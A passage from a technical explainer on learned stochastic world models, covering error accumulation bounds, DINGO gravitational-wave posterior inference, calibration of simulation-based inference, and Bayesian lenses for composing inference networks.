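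The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories exactly equals the sum of the step divergences, each averaged over the inputs that the reference program produces. This can give a much tighter bound than adding total variation distances. For example, if each step has a divergence of 0.0002, the inequality TV² ≤ KL/2 limits its total variation distance to 0.01, and adding these limits over thirty steps gives a bound of 0.30. Adding the divergences instead gives 0.006, and the same inequality then limits the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions to 0.055.

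If stage 1 used a different input distribution from the program's, each term in the sum can be up to c times as large, where c is the largest ratio of an input's frequency in the program to its frequency in training. For a kernel with two input bits and uniform training inputs, c is at most 4. A library of kernels trained in advance therefore still has a guarantee, though a weaker one.

### Which inputs the error refers to

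In the split above, the new error refers to the inputs q̃ that the trained program visits, and it then travels through reference steps. The same difference can also be written the other way round:

q̃_n − q_n = Σ_t P̃^(n−t) (P̃ − P) q_{t−1}

Here the errors are measured on the inputs q that the reference program visits, and they then propagate through trained steps. Trained steps are also stochastic maps, so the bound of n × e still holds. The bound of e/(1 − r) does not, because it now requires the trained step to contract. Training on reference inputs does not ensure this, since it does not constrain what the step does with inputs that the reference program never produces.

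Suppose the engineer replaces the wear rule with a network that can also output a blank record. The written rule never produces a blank, but if it received one it would treat the machine as worn. On intact and worn machines the network gives 1 per cent of its probability to a blank and is otherwise correct, so its error on reference inputs is 0.01. It never saw a blank in training, and when it receives one it returns another. After 30 days the record is blank with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26, and the total variation distance is also 0.26. After 300 days both are 0.95. If the engineer retrains the network to treat blanks as worn machines, the distance never reaches 0.02, even though the network still gives 1 per cent of its probability to a blank.

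Amico and colleagues recommend starting on reference inputs and switching to the program's own inputs late in training, because those inputs keep shifting while the earlier kernels change. The switch requires a reference step that can produce an output for inputs it would never normally receive, so it is possible with a written rule or a simulator but not with a recording of past events. Another way to recover the fixed limit is to bound the kernel's error on every possible input.

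In *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes*, Kumar, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) give a similar condition for networks that learn a transition from recorded trajectories. If the target process contracts and the training data cover the states that the network generates, the error from estimation stays bounded at any trajectory length. They leave open when accuracy on observed transitions carries over to generated ones.

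### The simulated programs

The random walk in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* has the same kind of leak as the blank records. One particle hops around a 5 × 5 grid through 60 layers of gates, each acting on two neighbouring sites. The trained gate occasionally creates a particle, which the reference gate never does. Stage 1 gave equal weight to the four possible occupancies of two sites, but many gates in the program almost always receive two empty sites. The median total variation error of a gate was 0.096, and the program ended with an average of 12.2 particles instead of one.

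The error in the expected number of particles per site, summed over the grid and halved, was 5.64. Retraining on the program's own inputs reduced it to 0.30, and REINFORCE reduced it to 0.08. The REINFORCE score used the same expected numbers, so the 0.08 is not evidence that the joint distribution of the sites is right. Neither total variation bound would have helped. One adds up the errors of the sixty steps, 0.096 each, and gives 5.8, which is uninformative because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The other requires a rule that contracts, and a rule that conserves particles does not.

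The fixed limit did match the results for a sampler of 12 spins with three-way interactions, which the chip cannot represent directly. The reference program redraws one spin at a time from its exact conditional distribution, and its estimated contraction factor is 0.28 per sweep through all the spins. The 12 spins have only 4,096 possible states, so every distance could be computed exactly. The error levelled off after about three sweeps, at roughly 0.6 times the predicted limit. Tightening the cap on the couplings raised this plateau from 0.024 to 0.46, and the predicted limit also rose.

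This is good evidence that errors fade as the theory predicts, but not quite a strict test of the bound, because the authors estimated the factor of 0.28 by diagonalising the transition matrix. Eigenvalues give the long-run forgetting factor, which can be lower than the one-step factor in the proof. The simulation also left out the chip's sparse wiring, which would add error.

A model of rabbits and foxes on a 16 × 16 grid had more accurate kernels, with a worst-case total variation error of about 0.01. Even so, summing this error over the 256 on-site updates in a single time-step gives a bound of about 2.56, which is again uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. REINFORCE training on the first 50 time-steps brought the average populations closer to the reference during those steps, but soon after step 50 they were further from it than they had been without this training.

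The market simulator has no reference step to query. Its data are the daily movements of 14 financial series from 2007 to 2026, and nobody can observe how the real market would have continued after a simulated week. Stage 2 therefore cannot be run on the program's own inputs, and the step error cannot be measured. The evaluation instead compared 1,200-day simulations with held-out data on three properties: correlations between series, the clustering of turbulent days, and the frequency of joint crashes. REINFORCE on 20-day runs lowered the combined error from 0.667 to 0.486, mostly by improving the clustering, but the error for joint crashes rose from 0.047 to 0.082.

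### Wasserstein errors can multiply

The bounds above are useless for a step that is always slightly off, like the thermometer that reads 0.01 °C too high, because the step's total variation error is at the maximum. Its Wasserstein error is small, but a later step can enlarge it.

The Lipschitz constant L of a step limits this growth: if two inputs are a distance d apart, their output distributions are at most L × d apart. Spitzer, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations*, prove the corresponding bound, using the version of the distance that averages squares:

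error after n steps ≤ Σ_i e_i × L_{i+1} × L_{i+2} × … × L_n

The step errors e_i are measured on inputs from the true process, and the constants are those of the learned steps. The constants must hold for all inputs, including those outside the training data. If every step has the same error e and the same constant L, the sum over n steps is e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

| Bound for a step error of 0.01 | 30 steps | 100 steps |
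|---|---|---|
| Total variation, no contraction | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Total variation, r = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein, L = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein, L = 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein, L = 1.1 | 1.64 | 1,378 |

An alarm with a sharp threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the Wasserstein bound gives nothing for a program that contains one.

### When exact steps give the wrong forecast

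Spitzer and colleagues derived this bound to compare two ways of forecasting fluids and waves from a coarse description of their current state. A direct forecaster learns to cover the whole interval in one step, while a cascade divides the interval into shorter steps and feeds the output of each step into the next.

The coarse picture omits fine detail that affects the future, so a cascade can be wrong even if every step is exact. For example, suppose cars are spread evenly around a long circular road, all driving at 1 km/h, half clockwise and half anticlockwise. An observer sees their positions but not their directions. After 16 hours, each car is 16 km from its starting point. A cascade of sixteen exact one-hour steps picks a new random direction every hour, because position gives no information about direction, so it typically moves a car only 4 km from its starting point. The authors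 call this memory loss. They prove that the total error differs from the memory error by at most the learning bound, so more accurate steps alone do not remove the memory error.

To test real forecasts, they simulated 10,000 futures for each test picture, keeping the coarse state the same and varying the fine detail. They scored the forecasts by comparing the means and covariances of image features, so the scores do not directly test the Wasserstein bound. Both methods learned from 16,000 pairs of states.

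| System | Direct forecast error | Cascade error | Steps chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler fluid flow | 57.3 | 16.3 | 10 |
| Surface flow with stronger fine-scale effects | 138.5 | 51.2 | 10 |
| Waves in an uneven medium | 115.9 | 36.7 | 5 |
| Nonlinear Klein–Gordon waves | 98.5 | 16.2 | 20 |
| Substance carried by a steady flow | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1 |

Short steps helped where the full jump was hard to learn. In the last system, where the future has a simple Gaussian distribution, every added step made the forecast worse, and the error reached 75 with 40 steps. Too many steps also hurt the other four systems. Memory loss may not be the only cause. The number of training pairs was fixed, so cascades with more steps learned from fewer separate trajectories. Giving every step the original picture as well removes the memory error if the steps are exact. In the experiments, this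 change reduced the error for the carried substance but not for Euler flow.

### Accurate averages are not enough

Many forecasting networks are trained to output a single value that minimises the squared error. The best such value is the mean of the possible outcomes. An error in the mean cannot serve as the step error e in either the total variation bound or the Wasserstein bound, because e must measure error in the whole distribution.

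Suppose a marker moves one unit left or right with equal probability at each step. A network that always predicts no movement gets the mean right, but its total variation and Wasserstein errors for a single step are both 1. After 30 steps, the true marker is typically about 5.5 units from its starting point, while the predicted marker has not moved. If an alarm sounds whenever the marker is more than 3 units from its starting point, the true probability that it is sounding after 30 steps is 0.58, but the network predicts 0.

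Spitzer and colleagues prove that, for their version of the Wasserstein distance, the error in the mean is a lower limit on the Wasserstein error, but the bounds require an upper limit. The two errors are equal in one special case, when both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance and only the mean is learned.

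## DINGO: a network that infers gravitational-wave sources

The trained steps described so far predict what happens next from a given state. A world model that takes in real measurements must also work backwards from an observation to its probable causes. When the factory alarm sounds, the operator wants to know whether the machine is worn. Before the alarm, the probability that the machine is worn, called the prior, is 0.2. A worn machine and an alarm occur together with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and an alarm occurs with probability 0.26 overall, so the probability after the alarm, called the posterior, is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. If the alarm stays silent, the posterior is 0.02/0.74 = 0.03. The stochastic map from observations to these posteriors is the Bayesian inverse of the detector, and it depends on the prior.

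With two conditions and two observations, the inverse is a table of four numbers. Astronomers face the same problem with about fifteen unknowns when they study gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that reach Earth after two black holes or neutron stars merge. Each detector's recording is about 8,000 complex numbers. DINGO (Deep Inference for Gravitational-wave Observations) takes these recordings and returns samples from an approximate posterior. It is an amortized inference network, so its developers train it once and can then apply it to each new event in seconds or minutes.

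### The forward model

A recording d is the sum of a signal and noise:

d = h(θ) + n

The list θ contains the masses and spins of the two bodies, their distance, sky position and orientation, and the time and phase of the merger. A program that approximates Einstein's equations computes the waveform h(θ). Astronomers usually treat the noise n as Gaussian, with a known strength S(f) at each frequency f. The probability density of a recording then depends only on what remains after subtracting the waveform. Caldarola, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning*, write it as

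p(d | θ) ∝ exp(−2 ∫ |d(f) − h(f, θ)|² / S(f) df)

This function of θ is the likelihood. Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior:

p(θ | d) = p(d | θ) p(θ) / p(d)

The evidence p(d) normalizes the posterior, as Z normalizes the Boltzmann distribution, and is also hard to compute. Conventional samplers explore the space of possible sources by repeatedly evaluating the likelihood. This takes days to weeks per event, according to *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026).

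### Training on simulated pairs

DINGO uses a method called neural posterior estimation:

1. Draw a source θ from the prior.
2. Compute its waveform and add random noise to get a recording d.
3. Adjust a normalizing flow q(θ | d), which takes the recording as an extra input, to raise its log-density at the θ that produced d.

The training loss is the average of −log q(θ | d) over millions of such pairs. No step requires the posterior, yet the exact posterior minimises the loss. The reason is that, among all simulated pairs with the same recording d, the sources θ follow the exact posterior for d. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

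average of −log q(θ | d) = average over d of KL(p(θ | d) ‖ q(θ | d)) + constant

The constant is the average entropy of the exact posteriors, which does not depend on the network. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. In the factory, 69 per cent of simulated alarms come from worn machines, so a network that outputs 0.69 as the probability of a worn machine has the lowest average loss on alarms.

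Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, list three reasons why a real network does not reach this minimum. Training stops after a finite number of steps, and the network may be unable to represent the posterior's shape. A real recording may also differ from all the simulated ones, in which case the loss does not constrain the answer, just as it did not for the blank records in the wear example.

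### Weighting the samples

Because the likelihood has a formula, Dax and colleagues could correct DINGO's samples with importance weights, as in a Boltzmann generator, a combination they call DINGO-IS. Each weight is p(d | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | d), and the average weight estimates the evidence, which astronomers use to compare models of the same recording. With n samples at efficiency ε, the statistical error of the log-evidence is √((1 − ε)/(nε)), or about 0.01 for 100,000 samples at 10 per cent efficiency.

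DINGO alternates many times between estimating the signal's arrival times and estimating the other parameters, which exploits a symmetry in the arrival times but leaves the density of the result unknown. The weights require a density, so Dax and colleagues fitted a second, small flow to the arrival times and weighted the times and the source parameters jointly. The network also had trouble learning the phase and often returned the prior for it, so they replaced its phase estimates with draws based on the likelihood at 5,001 possible phases.

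The training loss gives some protection against missed modes because it contains the forward KL divergence. It does not guarantee that a trained network covers the posterior for a real recording, although Dax and colleagues describe coverage as guaranteed. The loss is an average over simulated recordings, and a very thin tail can raise it only slightly. They report occasional thin tails, which make the estimated evidence too low until a sample lands in the neglected region. They recommend checking that the estimate settles as the number of samples grows.

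### The 2022 study

Dax and colleagues analysed 42 black-hole mergers with two waveform models. The median efficiency was 10.9 per cent with the faster model and 4.4 per cent with the slower one. On 64 processor cores, an event typically took less than an hour with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one. A conventional sampler would have needed several months with the slower model.

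They checked two events against conventional samplers. For GW151012, weighting reduced the largest discrepancy in any single parameter from 53.4 to 2.2 thousandths of a nat. Astronomers treat two results as indistinguishable when this figure is below 2. The log-evidence was −16412.88 ± 0.01 from DINGO-IS and −16412.73 ± 0.09 from the conventional sampler. The slightly lower value could mean that the network had missed part of the posterior, so they fitted a flow to a million samples from the conventional sampler and weighted those instead, which gave −16412.89 ± 0.01. They take this as support for DINGO-IS, but note that the two estimates are not fully independent.

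Low efficiencies marked the recordings on which the network did badly:

| Recording | Sample efficiency | Known or suspected problem |
|---|---|---|
| GW150914, the first detection | 28.8% | None |
| GW200129 | 0.1% and 0.4% with the two waveform models | A burst of detector noise, and possibly spin effects that neither model captures well |
| GW200322 | 0.0% and 0.1% | Mass near the edge of the training range; the "signal" may be noise |
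| A noise burst with no signal | About 0.001% | Nothing to infer |
| A recording built to mislead the network | 0.006% | Its unweighted answer almost matched the one for GW150914 |

The last test used a simpler network, which had an efficiency of 1.48 per cent on the real GW150914 data. Efficiency reflects errors anywhere in the fifteen-dimensional distribution, so it can be low even when the estimates of individual parameters are accurate. This was true of the unweighted estimates for some events with low efficiency.

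### Uses in 2026

The teams that run the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors now use DINGO to cross-check conventional results, according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the methods paper for their latest catalogue. The study of orbital eccentricity mentioned above used DINGO for most of its events. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) reached similar efficiencies with a separate package, with a median of 7 per cent across 38 events. Runs took between three minutes and an hour and a half for the 29 events with efficiencies above 1 per cent, and up to 35 hours for the others.

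Loud signals are harder for DINGO because they determine the source precisely, which confines the posterior to a tiny part of the prior. In *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources*, Santoliquido, Tissino and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 mergers for each of seven possible configurations of future detectors. Between 85 and 96 per cent of the signals had efficiencies above 1 per cent, but efficiency dropped sharply as the signal-to-noise ratio approached 1,000.

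Su, Yang and Wang ran into the same difficulty in November 2026 when they used DINGO to test general relativity (*Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*). For the stage when the two bodies spiral together, physicists write the signal's phase as a series in powers of the orbital speed, with coefficients that general relativity fixes. Su and colleagues let six of these coefficients each deviate by an unknown fraction, which is zero if the theory is right. The flow therefore inferred 20 parameters, and the separate phase step supplied a twenty-first. They trained a separate network for each of two events, using three million simulated signals per network.

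| | GW150914 | GW250114, about three times as loud |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn | 350,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Sample efficiency | 1.21% | 0.041% |
| Effective number of samples | 4,231 | 1,037 |
| Elapsed time, DINGO with weighting | 38 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Elapsed time, conventional sampler | 177 hours | 238 hours |
| Processor time, DINGO with weighting | 74 CPU-hours | 521 CPU-hours |
| Processor time, conventional sampler | 499 CPU-hours | 1,485 CPU-hours |

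The elapsed times overstate DINGO's speed advantage, because its runs used 128 processor cores and the conventional ones used 32 or 64. Training each network also took about 67 hours. DINGO therefore saves only a modest amount of time on a single event, but the GW150914 network also made possible a test that would hardly have been feasible with conventional sampling.

The six deviations are too strongly correlated to measure one by one, so Su and colleagues looked for the combinations that the data constrain best. For GW150914, the best-measured combination was about 0.16, with zero just inside the 90 per cent interval. To find out how often noise alone produces such an offset, they simulated and analysed 1,000 similar signals consistent with general relativity. Weighting took about ten minutes per signal, whereas the conventional sampler would have needed 177 hours per signal, or 20 years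 in total, on the same machine. The offset was at least as significant as the real one in 115 of the 1,000 simulations, so GW150914 gives no good reason to doubt general relativity. GW250114 also agreed closely with the theory.

A network of this kind is tied to the prior, waveform model and detector settings it was trained with. *Ab Initio Real-Time Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation*, a paper from July 2026, proposes a fast conventional sampler that needs no training and starts from the prior for every event. It compares the sampler with a neutron-star version of DINGO, which takes days to train and about a second to run.

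### When the waveform or the noise model is wrong

The likelihood used to weight the samples comes from the same waveform and noise models as the training data. Weighting therefore moves the samples towards the posterior that those models imply, even if the models are wrong.

Suppose a scale's reading is an object's weight plus Gaussian noise. In the model, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 gram, but its true standard deviation is 2 grams. With a flat prior, the model's posterior is a Gaussian centred on the reading, with a standard deviation of 1 gram. A network that has learned this posterior exactly has an efficiency of 100 per cent, but its 95 per cent interval, which extends 1.96 grams either side of the reading, contains the true weight in only 67 per cent of real weighings.

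Efficiency measures how closely the network's approximation matches the model's posterior. A burst of noise often lowers the efficiency, because the training data contained no such bursts, and the low value is then a useful warning. However, a signal can break the model's assumptions without lowering the efficiency. Caldarola and colleagues used a network trained only on undistorted signals to analyse signals distorted by the gravity of an object between the source and Earth. The efficiency dropped in some cases but not all.

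Astronomers therefore check the models separately. The likelihood in *GWTC-5.0* assumes Gaussian noise, nearly circular orbits, general relativity and no influence from the surroundings. Before inferring a source, the teams test the recording around each candidate for excess noise, and subtract any they find or leave out the affected times and frequencies. The 1,000 simulations by Su and colleagues used Gaussian noise and a single waveform model, so they cannot rule out that a noise burst or a waveform error caused the offset in GW150914.

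### Simulators with no computable likelihood

Many simulators can produce observations but cannot compute their probability. A simulated epidemic, for example, makes thousands of random choices about who infects whom. The likelihood of the resulting map of infections is a sum over every sequence of choices that leads to it, and there are far too many to add up. Neural posterior estimation still works, since it needs only simulated pairs of parameters and observations. But the importance weights can't be computed without the likelihood, so the user loses both the correction and the check they provide for each observation.

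The remaining test is to run the network on simulations whose true parameters are known. A 90 per cent credible region is a set of parameter values that contains 90 per cent of the posterior probability, usually the smallest such set. To estimate the expected coverage, one draws many parameter values from the prior, simulates an observation from each, and counts how often the network's region contains the true value. If the 90 per cent regions contain it in 820 of 1,000 simulations, the expected coverage is 0.82 and the network is overconfident. If they contain it in at least 900, the network is calibrated or conservative at that level.

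Simulation-based calibration is a closely related test. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a thesis that appeared online in 2026, describes the steps:

1. Draw a parameter θ* from the prior and simulate an observation x from it.
2. Draw L samples from the network's posterior for x.
3. Reduce each parameter list to one number, such as a single coordinate, and count how many of the L samples are below θ*. This count is the rank of θ*.
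4. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the network's posteriors are exact, θ* and the L samples all come from the same distribution, so each rank from 0 to L is equally likely. If the posteriors are too narrow, θ* often falls below or above all L samples, so ranks 0 and L are too common.

Both tests assume the simulator is right. The network for the faulty scale would pass them, because the simulated noise also has a standard deviation of 1 gram.

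### The overconfidence study

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured expected coverage for the main methods then in use. These included neural posterior estimation and a method that trains a classifier to tell matched pairs of parameters and observations from mismatched ones. The classifier's output gives the ratio p(x | θ)/p(x), which is multiplied by the prior to get the posterior. Other methods run simulations in several rounds, concentrating them on one observation. The oldest method, approximate Bayesian computation, keeps only the parameters whose simulated data resemble the real data.

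The seven test problems included an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars, and a gravitational-wave problem with two unknown masses. Hermans and colleagues used between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. For each setting, they trained five networks and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations, at levels from 5 to 95 per cent. Methods that target one observation had to start again for every test case, so the researchers tested those on only 300. Even so, evaluating one such method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortized one.

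Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations and for methods that target one observation, even though those methods are meant to save simulations. Hermans and colleagues suggest that this is because an early round can wrongly exclude some parameter values, and later rounds then run no simulations there that could reveal the mistake. Running more simulations reduced the overconfidence but was not guaranteed to eliminate it.

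Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same data consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, though some averages were still overconfident. Averaging raised coverage less reliably when each network was trained on a different resampling of the data.

Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide over ones that are too narrow, because wrongly excluding a true theory does more harm than failing to exclude a false one. This rule is reasonable for testing theories but suits a world model less well, because a posterior that is too wide still passes the wrong probabilities to the next component. An operator who relies on it may service intact machines.

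### Returning the prior passes the test

Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.2 that the machine is worn, whether or not the alarm sounds. The network is perfectly calibrated, since 20 per cent of all the machines are worn. But it is useless for telling which machines are worn, because the correct probabilities are 0.69 after an alarm and 0.03 otherwise.

The same holds for any simulator. If the network always returns the prior, its 90 per cent region is the same for every observation. The true parameters come from the prior, so 90 per cent of them fall inside that region. In simulation-based calibration, θ* and the L samples all come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. Less extreme errors can also cancel. If the 90 per cent regions cover the truth 82 per cent of the time for one half of the observations and 98 per cent for the other half, the average coverage is still 90 per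 cent.

The training loss does distinguish the two factory networks. It is 0.50 nats for the network that returns the prior and 0.25 for the exact posterior, which is the minimum. But that minimum is the constant in the formula for the loss, and nobody knows its value for a realistic simulator, so a loss of 0.30 could be nearly perfect or far from it. Coverage has a known target, but wrong posteriors can also reach it.

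The two measures can disagree about which network is better. Delaunoy trained several networks on 10,000 simulations of a falling feather to infer the strength of gravity and the drag. Simulation-based calibration rejected the normalizing flow (p = 0.00003) but not the classifier (p = 0.22). Yet the average log-density at the true parameters was 1.55 for the flow and 0.90 for the classifier, so the flow was closer to the exact posterior in average KL divergence.

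A stricter test ranks the samples by their distance from a randomly chosen reference point. Delaunoy reports a proof that, with unlimited test data, uniform ranks in this test imply an exact posterior. But the choice of reference point has to depend on the observation, because otherwise a network that returns the prior passes this test too.

### Remedies for overconfidence

The simplest remedy is to relabel the regions. If a network's 97 per cent regions cover the truth 90 per cent of the time, they can be reported as 90 per cent regions. This corrects the average coverage but not the shape of any individual posterior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) develops a related approach that adjusts one quantity at a time and does not try to calibrate the joint distribution. A component that needs several parameters together would therefore still receive a joint distribution whose calibration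 is unchecked.

Other remedies change the training. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, add a penalty for incorrect coverage to the loss. For each simulated pair of parameters and data, they estimate the fraction of the network's posterior probability that lies where the density is lower than at the true parameters. If the network is calibrated, these fractions are uniform between 0 and 1, so they sort them and penalise the squared distance from an even spacing. A network that always returned the prior would also minimise this penalty, so they keep the ordinary loss alongside it. On six test problems, coverage and average log-density were as good as or better than those of earlier methods.

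Delaunoy's thesis covers two more approaches. Balancing adds a term to the classifier's training that favours cautious answers, and later versions extend it to other methods. Its posteriors were often calibrated or too wide. The second approach uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights instead of relying on one. It is meant for simulators so slow that they can be run only a few times to produce training data, and it reduced overconfidence in the experiments.

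Overconfidence still occurs despite this work. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) introduces a single model that can answer many kinds of query about a simulator. After training on 30,000 simulations per problem, the model's posteriors had nearly correct coverage on most problems but were clearly overconfident on one, in which 92 of the observed numbers are irrelevant noise.

A stricter goal is correct coverage at every parameter value, not just on average over the prior. A method that always returns the prior fails this test, because its fixed region always contains some parameter values and never contains others. *RECAP* (2026) pursues this goal for a genetics simulator with 35 parameters. At twelve widely separated parameter values, it had the smallest average coverage error of the practical methods compared, and came close to an ideal method that runs new simulations at each value. The evaluation used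 144 observations per value, so each coverage estimate for a 90 per cent region has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and twelve points are very few in a space of 35 dimensions.

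## Bayesian lenses: a calculus for composing inference networks

DINGO inverts its whole forward model with a single network. If a world model has many stages, an engineer who changes one stage then has to train a new network for the whole model. The alternative is to train a small inference network for each stage and connect them in reverse order, from the observation back to the original cause. *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (Smithe, 2020) showed when this gives the right answer. Later papers extended the result into a calculus for exact and approximate inference.

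### The Bayesian inverse

Take a stochastic map f from causes x to observations y, and a prior π on the causes. Pushing the prior through f gives the overall probability of each observation, (f ∘ π)(y). A Bayesian inverse of f at π is a stochastic map f†_π from observations to causes that satisfies

f(y | x) π(x) = f†_π(x | y) (f ∘ π)(y)

Both sides of the equation equal the joint probability of x and y. On the left, one draws a cause, copies it and sends one copy through f. On the right, one draws an observation, copies it and sends one copy through the inverse. The equation uses only composition and copying, so it makes sense in any Markov category. For finite tables, dividing both sides by (f ∘ π)(y) gives Bayes' rule.

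The division fails for an observation of probability zero. In the factory, a serviced machine always ends the day intact. If someone asks what condition a machine was in this morning, given that it was serviced and is now worn, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the inverse outputs, so any answer is allowed. *Statistical models as natural transformations* (2026) states more generally that, for standard Borel spaces, an inverse always exists and is unique up to a set of observations with total probability zero.

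A trained network still outputs something for an impossible observation, and the definition puts no constraint on that output.

### A lens takes the prior as an input

The inverse depends on the prior as well as on f. If a machine is worn with probability p before the alarm sounds, the probability afterwards is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Prior probability of wear | After an alarm | After silence |
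|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

A Bayesian lens is a forward map f paired with a function that assigns to every prior a backward map from observations to causes. A lens is exact if its backward map at every prior is a Bayesian inverse of f, and approximate otherwise. The name comes from database theory, where a lens pairs a way of viewing part of a record with a way of updating the record when that part changes.

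The whole table above describes the detector's exact lens, but an ordinary inference network learns only one row. Suppose an engineer trains a network at a prior of 0.2 and it learns that row perfectly. If it is then installed in another factory where half the machines are worn, it still outputs 0.69 after an alarm, although the correct probability is 0.90. The detector has not changed, and the network would still pass every calibration test at its original prior.

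The prior can also change within a single factory. Suppose a machine starts intact, runs for a day and sets off the alarm, but the operator runs it again. The probability of wear is 0.69 after the alarm, and another day's running raises it to 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.75. A second alarm raises it to 0.96, but the network trained with a prior of 0.2 outputs 0.69 after both alarms.

The network's output in this example is easy to correct. Changing the prior probability of wear from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the prior odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Multiplying the network's odds of 2.25 by four gives 9, a probability of 0.90. The same correction works for samples if each one is weighted by the ratio of the new prior to the old. The correction cannot recover causes that the old prior excluded, and it magnifies the network's errors on causes that the old prior made rare.

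*PriorGuide* (2025) notes that changing the prior of a standard inference network has traditionally meant retraining it, which is impractical when the simulator takes a lot of compute. It instead adapts a trained network to a new prior at the time of use. Other researchers train a network on many priors so that the user can supply one as an input, which brings the network closer to the backward half of a lens. In *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024), the user describes the prior for each unknown as a histogram. On 100 simulated problems with two unknowns, the network's posterior means and standard deviations were close to the exact values. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) gives the network a description of both the prior and the likelihood, chosen from a fixed set of types. The output is a Gaussian approximation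 to the posterior, so it cannot represent two separate peaks.

### Exact inverses compose

Let f be a map from x to y and g a map from y to z. The composition theorem gives the inverse of the two-stage process:

(g ∘ f)†_π = f†_π ∘ g†_{f∘π}

To infer x from z, one first infers y from z and then x from y. The first step inverts g, using the prior on y that results from pushing π through f. The second step inverts f, using the original prior π. Inference therefore runs backwards through the model, using priors computed by running it forwards. This two-step inverse can differ from the inverse of the composite model only on observations of probability zero.

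For finite tables the proof takes two applications of the definition:

π(x) f(y | x) g(z | y)
= f†_π(x | y) (f ∘ π)(y) g(z | y)
= f†_π(x | y) g†_{f∘π}(y | z) (g ∘ f ∘ π)(z)

Summing over y turns the top line into the joint probability of x and z, and the bottom line into the composite inverse multiplied by the probability of z. Their equality is the defining equation for an inverse of g ∘ f.

Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023) compare the theorem to the chain rule behind backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation also works backwards through the stages, evaluating each stage's derivative at the value the earlier stages produced.

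In the factory, f is the wear rule and g is the detector. Suppose a machine is worn in the morning with probability 0.375. After a day's running, the probability is 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the alarm sounds, the detector's inverse at 0.5 gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine is worn in the evening. A machine worn in the evening was already worn in the morning with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, and one intact in the evening must have been intact in the morning. The composite inverse therefore gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 that the machine was worn in the morning. Applying Bayes' rule directly to the two-stage process gives the same answer.

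The result changes if the detector's inverse uses another prior:

| Prior used for the detector's inverse | Worn in the evening, given an alarm | Worn in the morning, given an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the correct one | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| 0.375, the morning prior | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 0.2, from an earlier training run | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The formula also determines which networks an engineer must retrain after a change. Replacing the detector affects only the detector's inverse, while replacing the wear rule affects both inverses because it also changes the prior on the evening condition. A change near the start of a long model can therefore make every later stage's network out of date.

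As a larger example, Braithwaite and colleagues consider how to learn the transition probabilities of a Markov chain from a sequence of observed states. They build the inverse of the whole sequence by combining many copies of the inverse of one transition with the inverses of copying and discarding. If the states are hidden and only noisy readings are available, one adds the inverse of the sensor at each step.

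### Ruling out impossible observations

Observations of probability zero are a practical concern when a network copies a value. If one detector output goes to two lamps, the lamps always agree. The inverse of the copying step takes the states of both lamps and returns the detector output, but if the lamps disagree, no output is correct.

*Dependent Bayesian Lenses* (Braithwaite and Hedges, 2022) removes the ambiguity by restricting each backward map to the observations that can occur under the given prior. The inverse is unique on this set, so the composition theorem holds exactly. The lenses are called "dependent" because the set of permitted inputs depends on the prior. In a programming language built on this idea, the compiler could reject a program that tries to update on an observation the prior rules out, such as disagreeing lamps.

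The construction requires every distribution to have a well-defined set of possible values, called its support. Finite tables and Gaussian maps meet this requirement, but it is a strong assumption in general. It is also hard to enforce on a trained network, which accepts any list of numbers of the right length. Checking whether a microphone recording could have come from the model is a difficult problem, unlike checking that two lamps agree.

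### Side-by-side inverses lose correlations

The theorem covers stages that run in sequence. Inverting two maps that run in parallel is less straightforward, because each inverse receives only its own part of the prior.

Suppose two machines share a bearing, so that both are worn with probability 0.2 and otherwise both are intact. Each has its own detector, and one alarm sounds while the other stays silent. The observations cancel out, so the correct probability that the machines are worn is still 0.2. The separate inverses are both exact and use the correct prior for their own machine, but they treat the two conditions as independent and give 0.69 for the machine with the alarm and 0.03 for the other.

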